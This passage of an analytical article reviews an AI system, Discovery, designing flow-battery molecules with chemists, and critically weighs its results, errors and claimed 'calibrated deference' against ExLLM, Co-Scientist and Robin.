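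## A laboratory campaign: designing a battery molecule

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues used a successor to CLIO, called Discovery, to design a molecule for a battery. Chemists made and measured two of Discovery's designs and gave it the results. CLIO had no such outside information in its HLE tests. In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Cheng and colleagues still call the newer system CLIO.

### The battery and the design goals

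A flow battery stores energy in two tanks of liquid and pumps the liquid through a cell to charge or discharge. Charging adds electrons to the molecules in the negative liquid, and discharging removes them. A molecule's redox potential is the voltage at which it takes up electrons. The battery's voltage is the difference between the potentials of its two liquids, so a more negative potential on the negative side is better. The molecule also has to dissolve well, because its concentration limits how much charge a litre of liquid can hold. It should also be reversible, meaning it gives electrons back at nearly the same potential at which it took them up.

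The campaign started from benzo[c]cinnoline, a molecule with three fused rings and two linked nitrogen atoms in the middle ring. The baseline was a version with two sulfonate groups, which help it dissolve. Other chemists had already shown that this version works in an alkaline flow battery.

The prompt mainly required a potential between −1.2 and −0.3 V, stability at pH 14 and a synthesis of fewer than five steps. A solubility of around 10 millimolar (mM) was acceptable. The baseline's potential was already in that range, at −0.762 V, and its solubility was 500 mM. Discovery could therefore meet the written goals with a molecule that didn't raise the voltage and was much less soluble than the baseline.

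### What changed from the 2025 loop

Discovery had two statistical models that predicted a molecule's potential and solubility, a formula that scored how hard the molecule would be to make, and a program called RetroChimera that planned its synthesis. It could also search the web during the later diagnosis and redesign. Cheng and colleagues gave it three specialist agents, each a language model loop with its own instructions. One proposed molecules, one ranked them and one assessed the synthesis routes. Discovery decided when to call each agent and how many lines of reasoning to run in parallel.

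Discovery also updates its belief graph as it works, whereas CLIO in 2025 built the graph only after its runs had finished. Discovery keeps conclusions in the graph even after revising them, and it retrieves material from the graph when it assembles the next prompt. When the chemists returned with their first measurements, Discovery had the goal, the new results and whatever it retrieved from the graph, but not the text of the earlier session. Cheng and colleagues call this change critical to the campaign, but they report no run without it.

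### From 17 candidates to a phosphonate

Discovery worked through three rounds without supervision. It started with four ideas: adding groups that donate electrons, putting extra nitrogen atoms in the outer rings, altering the ring system slightly, or attaching charged groups to help the molecule dissolve. It proposed attaching the charged groups through a carbon atom so they would pull fewer electrons from the rings and disturb the potential less. One result was a phosphonate with a predicted solubility of 20 mM, compared with 0.8 mM for the bare rings.

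In the second round, Discovery screened candidates by predicted solubility and ease of synthesis, then sent three to RetroChimera. Discovery set aside two that needed more than five steps to make. RetroChimera returned a two-step route for the phosphonate, so the third round produced six close variants of that molecule. The planned library had 40 to 60 molecules, but limits on calls to the language model forced Discovery to work in small batches.

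The search ended with four suggestions out of 17 candidates. The chemists judged the original phosphonate the easiest to make, and measured its potential at −0.895 V, about 130 millivolts (mV) better (more negative) than the baseline. In the second round, however, Discovery had tried to make the potentials less negative, because the predictor put most of the molecules near −2.0 V, below the target range. The carbon link probably accounts for more of the improvement.

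### Diagnosing the fault

The chemists tested reversibility with cyclic voltammetry, sweeping the voltage down and back while recording the current. A reversible molecule gives one peak in each direction. The phosphonate gave one peak on the way down but two on the way back, about 0.26 V apart. None of Discovery's predictors covered this behaviour.

The chemists gave Discovery images of the voltammograms with their own rough assessment, and asked for an explanation. They ran three separate analyses and used another language model to combine them. The analyses offered three explanations:

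- Hydroxide from the alkaline solution attaches to the molecule after it takes up electrons.
- The alkaline solution causes a hydrogen atom to move within the molecule, producing two forms.
- Potassium ions pair with the phosphonate group, so some molecules release their electrons at a different potential.

Discovery proposed nine experiments, and the chemists ran the three it ranked highest. The table gives the height of the second return peak divided by that of the first.

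| Experiment | Reasoning | Peak ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep at 10 to 500 mV per second | A fast sweep leaves a slow reaction less time to produce the second peak | 0.92 to 1.22, with no consistent fall |
| Change the potassium hydroxide from 0.1 to 1 molar | The ratio should change if hydroxide is involved | 1.22, 1.03 and 1.10, with no clear trend |
| Replace potassium with sodium or lithium | The ratio should change if the ions pair with phosphonate | 1.44 with sodium, 1.30 with lithium |

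The results count against hydroxide and favour ion pairing, but they don't settle the question. Lithium usually binds phosphonates more strongly than sodium does, yet sodium had the larger effect here. The supplement also lists the moving hydrogen atom as an open possibility.

All three analyses had concluded that a chemical step involving the alkaline solution followed the uptake of electrons. The experiments showed no sign of this step, but the supplement still marks the mechanism as "accepted" on the grounds that the three analyses agreed. As with CLIO's belief graph, agreement among runs can reflect a shared mistake.

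### The sulfonate replacement

After the diagnostic experiments, the chemists made a compound that had been recommended in the same analyses. It replaced the phosphonate with a sulfonate, which should pair more weakly with potassium.

| | Baseline | Phosphonate | Sulfonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redox potential | −0.762 V | −0.895 V | −0.854 V |
| Gain over baseline | | 133 mV | 92 mV |
| Return peak current divided by forward peak current | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
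| Charge returned divided by charge taken up | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Solubility in alkaline solution | 500 mM | 57.9 mM | 56.0 mM |

The sulfonate recovered a little over half of the peak current ratio that the phosphonate had lost. The charge figures help explain the phosphonate's fault. It returned most of its charge, but much of that came at the wrong potential, which would waste energy in a battery.

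At 1 mM, the sulfonate gave a single return peak. A second peak appeared at 5 mM, probably because the molecules clump together, and a useful battery needs far higher concentrations. The results were more encouraging in an alkaline flow cell, where the sulfonate lost 0.41% of its capacity per day over about ten days, compared with a published 0.74% for the baseline. The chemists found no clear evidence that it had decomposed.

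The loss of solubility far outweighs the voltage gain. Suppose a battery with the baseline compound runs at 1.2 V. The sulfonate would raise the voltage by about 8%, but a litre would hold only 11% as many molecules. If each molecule stores the same charge, the liquid would hold about 88% less energy.

The voltage gain may be slightly overstated because the supplement's plots show the baseline in 0.5 molar potassium hydroxide and the new compounds in 1 molar. The phosphonate's first return peak moved by about 50 mV between 0.25 and 1 molar, so the stronger solution could account for part of the gain. However, a group at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory independently repeated the synthesis and voltammetry, which makes a simple laboratory error less likely.

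### What the chemists contributed

The chemists and the system's developers chose the ring system, wrote the goals and supplied the tools. The chemists picked the phosphonate from Discovery's four suggestions, made it, recognised the split peak as a problem and asked for an explanation. They ran every experiment and decided to make the sulfonate. Discovery chose the search strategy, proposed the molecules and explanations, ranked the experiments and recommended the replacement.

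A chemist might well have thought of that replacement, since the baseline was a sulfonate and didn't have the fault. Cheng and colleagues concede that any electrochemist who knew the field might suggest trying a sulfonate, but they argue that Discovery's contribution was to derive the suggestion from an explanation that experiments could refute. The prompt may even have delayed the suggestion, because it listed "sulphonates" among the groups to avoid.

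### Calibrated deference

Cheng and colleagues say the campaign demonstrates "calibrated deference", the ability to adjust trust in tools, assumptions and explanations as evidence comes in. In their main example, Discovery accepted the redox potential predictor's values in the first round. In the second, it compared the predicted value for the bare rings, −2.0 V, with a reference value in the prompt of about 0.7 V for related molecules. It concluded that the predictor was wrong by about 2.7 V, stopped screening on predicted potential, and treated the predictions as useful only for comparing molecules.

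The reference value in the prompt had the wrong sign. The baseline's measured potential is −0.762 V, and Cheng and colleagues call the positive value "erroneous" in the supplement. With the correct sign, the gap would have been about 1.3 V. The predictor's actual error was 0.84 V for the baseline and about 1.15 V for each of the new compounds. Discovery therefore correctly judged the predictor unreliable, but about half of the discrepancy it reported came from the sign error. The published excerpts from its log contain doubts about the predictor but none about the reference value.

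Keeping the predictor for comparisons was reasonable because it ranked the baseline, sulfonate and phosphonate in the correct order, although it overestimated the differences. It predicted a gap of 440 mV between the baseline and the phosphonate, more than three times the measured gap.

Discovery missed a more basic error in the synthesis plan. RetroChimera's two-step route started from a quinoline, which has a different ring system from the target, so it would have produced the wrong molecule. Discovery warned about side products, but in the next round it called the phosphonate route "proven". According to the supplement, the real synthesis took five steps, but the procedures describe seven reactions, whose yields multiply to about 2% overall. Either count breaks the prompt's limit of fewer than five steps. Discovery had set aside two other molecules because their routes were too long, so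 the mistake may have determined which molecule the chemists made.

Comparing the rings in a starting material with those in the product should be much easier than planning a synthesis. Self-correction is supposed to work best when checking an answer is easier than producing one, but Discovery still failed to make this comparison, which a simple program could make every time.

The predictor, the reference value and the synthesis route all came from outside the model. All three were wrong, and Discovery caught only the predictor's error.

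Cheng and colleagues describe the ability as "present but inconsistent". They note that Discovery began to doubt the predictor only after using it for a round, and that it ranked its explanations so carefully partly because it was prompted for an explanation. Calling the ability "calibrated" also goes beyond what they measured. A calibrated system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but the supplement lists 17 hypotheses and their outcomes without probabilities to compare with them. A direct test would give Discovery accurate tools in some runs and faulty ones in others, then count how often it rejects each kind.

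### A comparison with ExLLM

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared Discovery with ExLLM, an optimiser in which a language model combines and alters molecules and a program keeps the best. Both used GPT-5.2 and could score 500 molecules per run. The score $F$ was the geometric mean of four values between 0 and 1, for solubility, potential, ease of synthesis and similarity to the starting rings:

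$$F = (f_{\text{sol}} \cdot f_{\text{pot}} \cdot f_{\text{syn}} \cdot f_{\text{sim}})^{1/4}$$

A very low value on any of them therefore drags down the whole score. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over six runs, first when the systems received only the scores and then when they also received approximate targets.

| Information | Result | ExLLM | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Best molecule | 0.586 ± 0.032 | 0.544 ± 0.065 |
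| Scores only | Average of ten best | 0.525 ± 0.011 | 0.504 ± 0.059 |
| Scores and targets | Best molecule | 0.607 ± 0.025 | 0.599 ± 0.095 |
| Scores and targets | Average of ten best | 0.543 ± 0.008 | 0.578 ± 0.103 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Discovery benefits more from knowledge of the problem. That may be true, but with only six runs and so much variation, chance could explain Discovery's improvement and every difference between the two systems.

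The scoring formula gives better support to their case for reasoning about tools. It rates a predicted potential $E$ as

$$f_{\text{pot}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(E+1.0)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right)$$

which is highest at −1.0 V. The phosphonate's predicted potential of −2.04 V earns only 0.12, while its measured potential of −0.895 V would earn 0.98. An optimiser that has to trust the predictor would tend to reject this molecule, whereas Discovery could drop the criterion.

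The chemists also made three molecules that ExLLM had designed in an earlier run that used an older model, a simpler score and 2,500 evaluations. Two improved on the baseline's potential by only 12 and 32 mV, and the third was too irreversible to use. All three had a solubility below 1 mM. However, the two usable ones had a peak current ratio of 0.65, which was better than the ratios of the baseline and both of Discovery's compounds.

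The molecules differed in solubility because Discovery chose acidic groups, which become charged and dissolve well in alkaline solution, while ExLLM relied on groups that need a less alkaline one. The predictor assumed neutral water. Discovery's prompt specified pH 14, whereas ExLLM had a numerical score that did not account for it. The comparison therefore tests the information each system had as well as its reasoning.

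### What one campaign can show

The campaign shows that a loop can help chemists respond to a disappointing measurement. Discovery suggested experiments that narrowed the possible explanations, and the change it proposed helped. But we can't tell from a single success how often this would happen, or how much the loop contributed, since Cheng and colleagues ran no control campaign. One useful control would give the same language model the same tools and measurements in an ordinary conversation. Another would give the chemists the same time without an AI system.

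The campaign also provides little evidence about intrinsic self-correction. A voltammogram revealed a fault that the design process had missed, and further measurements tested the explanations. Success with these measurements doesn't suggest that the model could have found the fault by rereading its own work.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

Two other systems combine reflection with laboratory work, and Nature Asia notes that *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026. One is Google's Co-Scientist, which has a reflection agent that reviews hypotheses like a peer reviewer. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this agent depends on web search. They gave it ideas that other researchers had already published, which should score low for novelty. Its average novelty score for them was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38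 with it. Search hardly improved the agent's judgement of correctness. On GPQA, its chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one rose only from 64.3% to 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of Co-Scientist's drug candidates later worked against leukaemia cells, including three of the first five, which oncologists had chosen from a list of 30. Gottweis and colleagues report no laboratory test of candidates produced without the reflection agent.

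Robin, built by FutureHouse, uses laboratory results to revise its list of possible drugs. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In the first round, a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK helped retinal cells take up particles, a process that weakens in the disease. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug on the next list that also blocks ROCK, had a larger effect. Ghareeb and colleagues didn't compare this list with one made without the first round's results. Robin can run ten analyses of the same data and look for a consensus. Its analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase.
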